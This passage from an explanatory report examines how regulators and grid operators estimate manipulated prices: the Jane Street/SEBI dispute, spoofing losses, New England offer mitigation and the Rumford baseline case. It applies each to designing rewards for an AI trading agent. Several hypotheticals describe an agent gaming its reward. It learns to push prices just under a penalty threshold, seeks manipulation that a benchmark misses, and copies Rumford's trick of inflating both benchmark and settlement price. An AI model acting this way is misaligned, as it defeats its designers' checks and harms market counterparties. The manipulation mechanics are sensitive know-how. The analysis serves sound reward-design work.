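The firm earned nearly six rupees on options for each rupee it lost elsewhere. The uneconomic-trading test described earlier is meant to detect this pattern, but a firm that hedges its options would also lose money on the hedge when the options gained. Buying bank shares does offset the risk of holding options that gain from a falling index. A hedge should be about as large as the exposure it offsets, so a judge would want to compare the two sizes on each day, which totals over 27 months don't show. SEBI's demand covers only about 13 percent of the total profit in the table.

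Jane Street denied manipulation before the Securities Appellate Tribunal (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 5 October 2026). Its appeal relies on two reviews from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. Both reportedly found no proof that the firm's trades had influenced index prices to benefit its options, and both recommended no further action. According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's order, which may explain part of their disagreement with it. But if the firm's account of the reviews is right, people with access to the exchange's records and no stake in the firm's profits examined many of the same months and reached opposite conclusions.

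The case is unfinished, and nobody has yet ruled on whether the index prices were artificial. SEBI lifted the trading ban on 21 July 2025, after the firm deposited the money. That September the tribunal paused SEBI's own hearing, according to The Telegraph's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*. In October 2026 the tribunal finished hearing arguments over which records SEBI must hand over and reserved its order, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*.

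The records in dispute matter for any estimate of a but-for price. Jane Street wants order logs with timestamps, prices, quantities and counterparties. SEBI says it has already shared the data it relied on, and that counterparties are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. That is reasonable as far as collusion is concerned, but an expert estimating how other traders reacted to the firm's purchases would need to see what those traders did, and it would help to know which orders came from the same trader.

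A scheme of the kind SEBI alleges can also avoid some versions of the penalty. Suppose an agent trades contracts that move one for one with an index, which are simpler than options. In the morning, the agent buys the underlying shares and raises the index from 1,000 to 1,005. With the index at 1,005, it takes a position that gains $2 million for every point the index falls. It then sells the shares, the index returns to 1,000, and the contracts settle at 1,000. The agent's profit is $10 million from the contracts minus its loss on the shares.

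The gap is zero at settlement, so a penalty applied only then would be zero. Crediting the contracts as though the index had settled at the benchmark wouldn't change the agent's profit either, because the index did settle there. To bring that profit to zero, designers would have to revalue the agent's entry into the contracts as well, as though it had taken the position at 1,000. A penalty applied at every step would also capture the 5-point gap for as long as it lasted.

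Some proposed reforms have the same limitation. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that SEBI calculate the settlement price over a longer window or cap each trader's share of trading in the hours before expiry. A longer window makes the settlement price harder to move, but the agent in this example never needs to move it. A cap would help if it also applied in the morning.

### Losses from orders that never trade

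Losses from spoofing are harder to estimate than losses from a manipulative purchase, because the orders that move the price are cancelled before they trade. An expert has to estimate what the price would have been without those orders and then decide whose losses to count.

Suppose an expert estimates that a spoofer's fake bids raised a share price by 2 cents for half a minute. In that time the spoofer sold 5,000 shares and other traders sold 35,000. By this estimate, buyers overpaid by 2 cents on 40,000 shares, or $800. The other sellers received $700 of this, and the spoofer received $100. The loss is $800 if the expert counts everyone who overpaid and $100 if the expert subtracts the innocent sellers' gains. Both figures are proportional to the estimated price effect, so if the true effect was 1 cent, both are twice as large as they should be.

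Tremacoldi-Rossi's *Manipulating Algorithmic Markets* gives a way to estimate price effects of this sort from data. The paper studies a practice close to spoofing, in which a trader places buy and sell orders that would trade with each other. Exchanges provide a tool that prevents such trades. At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, it cancels the waiting order by default and leaves the incoming one to trade with other people's orders. Until then, other traders can take the waiting order as a sign that somebody wants to trade at that price. If the trader never meant it to trade, it works much like a spoofing order.

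He can identify every such event from the pattern of cancellations, without judging anyone's intent. To measure the effect, he uses the short delay between when the exchange matches a trade and when it publishes news of the trade. This delay varies almost randomly. Orders that reach the exchange just before publication meet almost the same market as those that arrive just after, but only the later orders can be reactions to the news. The difference in price movements between the two groups therefore estimates the effect of the news.

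As many as 4 percent of trades include at least one match between a trader's own orders. Self-trading moves prices in the direction that benefits the trader, because others revise their quotes and some trade the same way. Tremacoldi-Rossi attributes almost 10 percent of flash events (sudden large price moves) in US futures to self-trading that draws other traders in.

For a designer, this is cheaper than trading at random, since the exchange supplies the randomness. It could also help correct the earlier impact formulas, which treat a cancelled order as having no effect. A designer could measure the average effect of a cancelled order of a given size and distance from the best price, and add it to the modelled impact. However, the method estimates only the very short-term effect of learning about an event. Estimating effects over minutes also requires assuming that the event's average direct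 effect on later trades is the same whether or not those trades also react to the ones in between.

Like the impact formulas, the method gives only an average, but a court deciding damages needs to know how far one trader moved the price on one afternoon. An average is less of a problem in a reward, because the agent repeats its behaviour thousands of times and an error on one occasion matters little if the average is right.

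Convictions would make a poor sample for calibrating estimates of but-for prices. Tremacoldi-Rossi notes that most studies of manipulation rely on cases in which regulators succeeded, and the traders who were easiest to catch may not be typical. A benchmark tuned to these cases would be best at measuring obvious manipulation, so an agent trained against it would have an incentive to find less obvious kinds.

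### Which methods a reward could use

| Method | What it needs | Use in a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the price with related prices | Past data, and prices the agent can't move | At every step |
| Adding up average effects by type of order | Large samples with precise timestamps | At every step |
| Checking whether the price falls back once the trader leaves | Prices after the trading stops | At the end of an episode |
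| Checking whether trades lose money on their own | Trading profit kept apart from contract payments | At the end of an episode, after allowing for hedges |
| Ruling out other causes, such as a drought | Someone who knows the market | Only for causes listed in advance |
| Deciding whether the trader had a legitimate reason | Evidence of purpose and a view of what the asset is worth | No reliable substitute |

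Designers can use hindsight when training an agent because it doesn't need its reward immediately. They can let an episode finish, look at what happened afterwards and then penalize the agent. This delay slows learning, since the agent has to work out which of its many orders caused the penalty. Like a regulator, an agent that keeps learning while it trades real money must act before it can see what happens afterwards.

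The collapse in the soybean market on 20 July was the clearest sign of a corner, but in ordinary trading the price impact of an honest parent order also fades when the order ends. A reward that penalized every reversal would therefore penalize a pension fund's broker as well as a manipulator. The size and timing of the reversal distinguish a corner, so a program would need to know what size and timing to expect for honest orders in that market.

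A designer might imitate the courts' caution by penalizing only gaps that are too large to be chance. With the precision of Pirrong's comparison, a rule of three standard errors would ignore any gap below about 65 cents on a $100 price over one day. An agent could push the close by 40 cents every day without penalty, and it would soon learn how large a gap the rule allows. The rule would also penalize some random errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, a million steps without any manipulation would produce about 1,350 penalties for prices that seem too high. Courts can use a high standard of proof because traders don't get to test it a million times. In a reward, a small penalty for every estimated gap is safer than a large penalty above a threshold.

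The penalty weight could be based on damages. Pirrong argues that fines equal to the harm work well if regulators detect nearly every manipulation and the manipulator can afford to pay. Training meets both conditions if the benchmark is good, because the program can penalize every gap it detects and the agent can't run out of money. In the closing-price example, the counterparty to the agent's contracts loses $1 million for each dollar that the agent adds to the close, so the weight is 1,000,000. If other people's contracts worth $19 million per dollar also settle at the close, a weight based on everyone's losses would be 20 million. The client's honest order, which raised the close by 10 cents, would then cost $2 million, the full value of the shares. Most of those other losses have a matching gain on the opposite side of a contract. Counting only the agent's own counterparties keeps the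 weight at 1,000,000, which was already too high for the client's order.

Pirrong ruled out a drought and a strike by working out how each would affect relative prices. A program can run the same check if someone has listed the possible causes and their effects beforehand. If a cause that nobody listed moves the price, the program penalizes the agent as though the agent had moved it.

Judge Sullivan's question, whether DRW had a legitimate reason to bid, is harder to automate because the answer depended on an argument about the value of daily cash payments that the market had not yet accepted. The closest automated test uses the second agent described earlier, which was trained without contracts. If that agent would also have bid $100.40, the price is legitimate by this test. But if its training data reflected the old, low price, the agent would not bid more, and the test would count DRW's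 bids as manipulation, as the CFTC did.

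## Power markets that already compare prices with and without a participant

Operators of US wholesale electricity markets routinely recalculate prices as though a seller had behaved differently, and they act on the results before buyers pay. An independent system operator (ISO) runs a region's grid and the auctions in which power plants sell electricity. Each owner submits an offer stating the price at which its plant will run. Software finds the cheapest set of plants that can meet demand without overloading a transmission line, and calculates a price in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh) for each location on the grid. In simple cases, that price equals the offer of the last plant needed there.

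An owner can sometimes raise the price by asking for more than its plant costs to run. To limit this, operators use a conduct-and-impact test, which ISO New England's External Market Monitor (2020) calls the best practice. The monitor is Potomac Economics, a consulting firm that reviews the market independently. The conduct step checks whether an offer exceeds the plant's reference level, an estimate of what a competitive owner would ask, by more than a threshold. The impact step checks whether the offer raised the price by more than a second threshold. If it fails both steps, the operator replaces the offer with the reference level, which is known as mitigation. (A reference level is unrelated to a reference price.)

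### One test in New England

ISO New England's *Market Rule 1, Appendix A*, in the version effective February 2025, sets tight thresholds for plants in a constrained area, where the transmission lines bringing in cheaper power are full. An offer fails the conduct step if it exceeds the reference level by more than 50 percent or $25, whichever is lower. It fails the impact step if it raises the price by more than 50 percent or $25, whichever is lower.

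Suppose a town needs 500 megawatts (MW). A full transmission line brings in 300 MW at $30 per MWh. A gas plant in the town can supply the other 200 MW, and its reference level equals its true cost of $40. The only alternative is an oil plant offered at $110. If the gas plant's owner offers its power at $85, the plant still sells its power and the local price is $85. The offer is more than $20 above the reference level, so it fails the conduct step. The software then recalculates the price with the offer lowered to $40 and gets $40. The $45 difference fails the impact step, so the owner receives $40.

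| Gas plant's offer | Price with offers as submitted | Price after the test | Distance of the submitted price from the no-order price of $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | $40 | $70 |
| $60 | $60 | $60 | $50 |
| $85 | $85 | $40 | $25 |

The owner can ask $60 without failing, and at that price it makes $4,000 an hour above cost.

The last column shows why the operator doesn't use the no-order price. Without the gas plant, the town would pay $110 for oil, so the plant lowers the price even when its owner inflates the offer. A penalty on the distance from the no-order price would be largest for the honest offer. The operator uses its second price to estimate the innocent-conduct price, which assumes that the plant still sells but makes a competitive offer. A market-making agent may need the same kind of benchmark, since part of its job is to keep prices steadier than they would be without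 it.

The second calculation also replaces the offers of every plant that failed the conduct step, not just one owner's. Suppose two owners each have a 125 MW gas plant in the town and both ask $85. Replacing one offer with $40 leaves the price at $85, because the town still needs the other plant. Neither owner affects the price when tested alone, but replacing both offers lowers it by $45. Designers who train several agents for the same firm could miss this combined effect if they removed one agent at a time.

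Thresholds are much looser where competition is stronger. ISO New England's system-wide test applies to a pivotal supplier, one whose plants the region needs to meet demand and reserves. That supplier's offer may exceed the reference level by up to 300 percent or $100, and the price may rise by up to 200 percent or $100, whichever is lower in each case. Offers of $85, as in the example, and $140 would both pass. Outside constrained areas, NYISO, the New York operator, uses the same limits on offers and, like ISO New England, exempts offers below $25. NYISO tightens the limits when a line into a constrained area is full.

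The Midwestern operator, MISO, has calculated a separate threshold for each area that is often short of transmission. Potomac Economics' *Narrow Constrained Area Mitigation Thresholds* (2016) lists thresholds from $22.31 to $100 per MWh. They depend on the fixed cost of a new peaking plant (one that runs only when demand is high), what such a plant would earn, and how many hours a year the lines are full. Potomac Economics took the fixed cost to be $92.75 per kilowatt a year. If the plant earned $40 of that, spreading the rest over 2,000 hours would give a threshold of about $26 per MWh. Such a margin leaves owners room to recover costs that the reference level omits.

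ISO New England doesn't always recalculate the price. For energy sold a day ahead, it measures an offer's impact as the local price minus the price at a central trading hub. This method has the same weakness as predicting a share's price from an index. If the local price is high because a power line is out of service, the whole difference still counts as the effect of the offer.

The test also cannot replace an offer that an owner never made. In the example, an owner who falsely reports a breakdown raises the price to $110 without submitting a high offer. The operator's monitoring staff, the Internal Market Monitor, look for this separately. Among other things, they check for missing output above 10 percent of a plant's capacity or 100 MW, whichever is lower. They ask the owner to explain and can refer the case to the federal regulator.

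Another rule deals with outside exposure, such as financial transmission rights, which pay their holder the difference between the day-ahead prices at two places. The holder could widen that difference with virtual bids, which are day-ahead offers to buy or sell with no plant or customer behind them. ISO New England caps the payment for any hour in which the market accepts such bids near either place and the day-ahead difference exceeds the difference on the day itself. The cap is the hour's share of what the holder paid for the right, so a right that cost $7,200 for a 720-hour month can pay at most $10 for that hour. The rule requires no estimate of how far the bids moved the price. Designers could copy it almost directly for an agent whose contracts are known.

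### How sellers can influence their own reference levels

ISO New England estimates reference levels in three ways, and uses the first that it can calculate:

1. **Accepted offers.** It takes the mean or the median of the plant's accepted offers over the past 90 days, whichever is lower, and adjusts for changes in fuel prices. It counts only days on which the plant ran because its offer was cheap enough.
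2. **Past prices.** It averages the local price over the cheapest quarter of the hours in which the plant ran during those 90 days, comparing peak hours with peak hours, and again adjusts for fuel.
3. **Costs.** It adds up fuel, emissions allowances, maintenance and opportunity costs, which are profits the plant gives up later by running now.

If the cost figure is higher than the other two, the operator uses that instead.

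An owner can raise the accepted-offers figure by making slightly inflated offers. In the example, imports at $30 undercut the gas plant whenever the line has room, so the plant runs only when the town depends on it. If the owner asks $60 for 90 days and the market accepts each time, the reference level rises to $60 and the limit on its next offers rises to $85, the price that originally failed the test. The cost figure of $40 doesn't bring the level back down, because it normally takes over only when it is higher or the owner requests it. Competition guards against this, because an owner who faces rivals at $45 can't get an offer of $60 accepted. Using the lower of the mean and the median also limits the effect of a few high offers.

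The past-prices method can reward an owner for running less. If local prices are spread evenly between $40 and $100, a plant that asks $40 runs in every hour, and the cheapest quarter of those hours averages $47.50. A plant that asks $60 runs only when the price is above $60, so the cheapest quarter of its hours averages $65. The owner loses some profitable sales but gains a higher limit for the hours when it has market power.

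Cost estimates depend on information from the owner. Suppose the gas plant burns 8 units of gas per MWh at $4 a unit and spends $8 on allowances and maintenance, so its cost is $40 per MWh. If the owner says that gas will cost $6, the reference level rises to $56 and the limit on the plant's offer rises from $60 to $81. ISO New England requires an invoice, a supplier's quote or similar evidence within five business days, and uses its own estimate of the fuel price if that is lower. An owner who fails to supply the evidence in a period when its plant could have had market power loses the right to submit fuel prices for two months, or for six months after a repeat. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates these markets, approved a change that lets submitted fuel prices vary with the amount of gas a plant needs.

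Opportunity costs are hard to estimate because no invoice records them. *2025 Assessment of the ISO New England Electricity Markets* (2026), by the External Market Monitor, lists the plants for which estimates are hardest. They include hydroelectric dams and batteries, whose costs are almost entirely opportunity costs. The owner of an oil-fired plant with a limited tank may also ask for a high price because they expect to need the oil later in the week. ISO New England estimates this opportunity cost by forecasting each such plant's most profitable schedule over the next seven days. The owner's forecast may still differ from ISO New England's, and it may be more accurate.

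The operator must also show owners their reference levels. This helps honest owners correct mistakes, but it also shows dishonest owners the exact limit. A trading agent that can see a benchmark's errors has the same advantage.

### How often operators replace offers, and their mistakes

Mitigation is rare in New England. In its *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026), ISO New England's Internal Market Monitor counts 399 plant-hours of mitigation in 2025. That is 0.02 percent of the 1.94 million plant-hours that were open to mitigation, and about 0.3 percent of the 132,000 in which a preliminary check found possible market power. The External Market Monitor reports a higher figure, about 2.6 percent of hours, because it counts every hour in which the operator replaced at least one plant's offer in the real-time market.

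Over 70 percent of real-time mitigation concerned plants that the operator had manually ordered to run or needed for local reliability. The operator skips the impact step for these plants because their offers mostly affect side payments to the plant rather than the market price. For manual orders, the offer may be at most 10 percent above the reference level, and the operator replaced offers in 210 of 1,106 plant-hours. The system-wide test covered over 60,000 plant-hours a year between 2021 and 2025 and led to mitigation in 206 plant-hours in total over that period.

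Of those 206 plant-hours, 175 were in 2022. On 24 December that year, ISO New England replaced the offers of nine plants belonging to one company for several hours. The External Market Monitor considers this mitigation inappropriate and says it significantly affected the market that day. If it lasted most of the day, it would account for nearly all of the 175 plant-hours, and most uses of the system-wide test in five years would have been mistakes. ISO New England has since fixed two of the problems that led to the episode. The monitor still objects to a rule that keeps mitigation in place until the company has gone a full hour without being pivotal, even if its offers would no longer fail. It wants the operator to repeat both steps every hour.

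An exact recalculation can give wrong results when its inputs are poor, as a newer market shows. In March 2025, ISO New England began buying reserves a day ahead. A seller collects a fee, and pays out if the next day's price rises above a set level. The seller's main cost is therefore the payout it expects, which ISO New England often estimated at under $1 per MWh. An offer from a plant with no fuel cost to cover failed the conduct step if it exceeded the higher of $2 and twice the estimated payout. Actual payouts were often above $20, so a cautious seller with no market power could reasonably have asked for more than $2.

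To measure the impact, the software ran the day-ahead market a second time with estimated competitive offers. The impact threshold could be as low as $1.50. The External Market Monitor found that the operator replaced reserve offers far more often than energy offers. The replacements fell disproportionately on small suppliers, and often came when demand was low or moderate and market power was unlikely. In 2026 ISO New England proposed a $3 minimum for the threshold after observing what it called unintended outcomes. Even if the second run calculated its price correctly, the estimated offers it used left out the seller's risk.

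The Internal Market Monitor also recalculates a whole year of day-ahead prices with every plant's energy offer set to its estimated cost. In 2025, actual prices were 2.7 percent higher than the recalculated prices. From 2021 to 2023, actual prices were 0.6 to 2.2 percent lower, so either plants were offering below cost or the monitor's cost estimates were too high. The monitor attributes some of the change to gas plants, which offered below cost less often in 2024 and 2025. Even cost estimates based on fuel prices and engineering data leave it uncertain whether a markup of a few percent is real.

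### Paying customers for electricity they didn't use

Operators also pay some large customers to use less electricity when it is scarce. Nobody can meter electricity that a customer didn't use, so the operator estimates the customer's normal use, called a baseline, and pays for the difference between the baseline and actual use. The customer's earlier behaviour determines the baseline, so it has the same weakness as a benchmark set at the pre-trade price.

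Rumford Paper Company ran a paper mill in Maine that generated electricity for itself. It joined a New England programme that set a mill's first baseline over five days. According to FERC (2013), the mill cut its own generation by about 30 to 40 MW during those days and drew more power from the grid instead, which raised its baseline. FERC's enforcement staff alleged that it then offered reductions every day at the lowest permitted price, which kept the inflated baseline from updating. The staff called the resulting savings phantom load reductions.

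Suppose a mill normally buys 10 MW and raises this to 45 MW for the five days. When it goes back to 10 MW, the programme records a reduction of 35 MW. At $60 per MWh for ten hours, the mill receives $21,000 a day without cutting its normal purchases. If grid power costs the mill $20 per MWh more than generating its own, the extra purchases cost it $84,000 over the five days, which it recovers after four days of payments.

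FERC concluded that the consultancy Competitive Energy Services and its managing member, Richard Silkman, had proposed the scheme to Rumford. It also found that Lincoln Paper and Tissue, which owned another mill in Maine, had inflated its baseline. The conduct took place in 2007 and 2008, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England*.

| Party | Civil penalty | Profits to repay | What followed |
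|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | $10,000,000 | $2,836,419 | Settled in March 2013 without admitting or denying the allegations |
| Lincoln | $5,000,000 | $379,016 | FERC asked a federal court to affirm the order |
| Competitive Energy Services | $7,500,000 | $166,841 | FERC asked a federal court to affirm the order |
| Richard Silkman | $1,250,000 | none | FERC asked a federal court to affirm the order |

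Rumford was bankrupt, so FERC accepted $3,036,419, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013). That is only $200,000 more than the profits Rumford had to give up. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy, issued that August, cited the seriousness of the violations and the lack of any effort to remedy them. Later that year, FERC petitioned the court over the three unpaid penalties, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Petitions District Court to Affirm Penalties in ISO-NE Demand Response Cases* (2013).

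By the time Rumford settled, FERC's regulations defined demand response as a reduction from a customer's "expected consumption". This defines what the payment is for, but someone still has to estimate the expected consumption. Energy efficiency payments depend on a similar estimate, and PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, and MISO have recently asked FERC to let them stop buying energy efficiency as though it were a supply of power. The External Market Monitor recommends the same change in New England, partly because it has found opportunities for gaming there and in other markets.

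A trading agent could copy Rumford's method. Suppose its benchmark is the 3:50 p.m. price and its contracts pay according to the 4:00 close. The agent can buy at 3:45, raise the price by 10 cents, and then buy just enough to keep it there. The gap between the benchmark and the close is zero, although the agent has raised both. Choosing the benchmark time at random after the agent has traded would make this harder, as long as the agent can't afford to hold the price up all day.

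### What a continuous market lacks

An electricity market operator runs the software that sets the price, so it can change one offer, hold the others fixed, and rerun the calculation to get the price the market would have produced. It doesn't need to estimate how fast price impact fades. In a continuous order book, no program reproduces the traders' decisions that set the price.

The operator also has some justification for holding the other offers fixed within a single auction, because rivals can't respond to an offer they haven't seen. The assumption is weaker over weeks. If an owner regularly inflates its offers, rivals may learn that they can ask for more too, and the recalculation leaves their higher offers in place unless they also fail the conduct step. The estimated impact is then too small. Designers have the same problem when simulated traders learn alongside the agent.

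A gas plant's fuel use can be measured and gas has a published price, so the market operator can estimate a competitive offer without deciding why the owner asked for more. A share has no production cost to compare with a bid, so the designers of a trading agent's reward would again have to decide why the agent traded.

Even with these advantages, operators look only for large effects. In a constrained area, ISO New England lets an offer raise the price by 50 percent, from $40 to $60, before it steps in. The 40-cent increase on a $100 share in earlier sections is a rise of 0.4 percent.

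The nearest equivalent in share trading is the closing auction at many stock exchanges. The exchange collects orders and calculates a single price by a published rule, so it could rerun the auction without one trader's orders, or with only client orders. An agent's designers usually couldn't, because they don't see everyone else's orders. Exchanges also tend to publish the imbalance between buying and selling before the auction ends, and a rerun couldn't undo other traders' responses to that figure.
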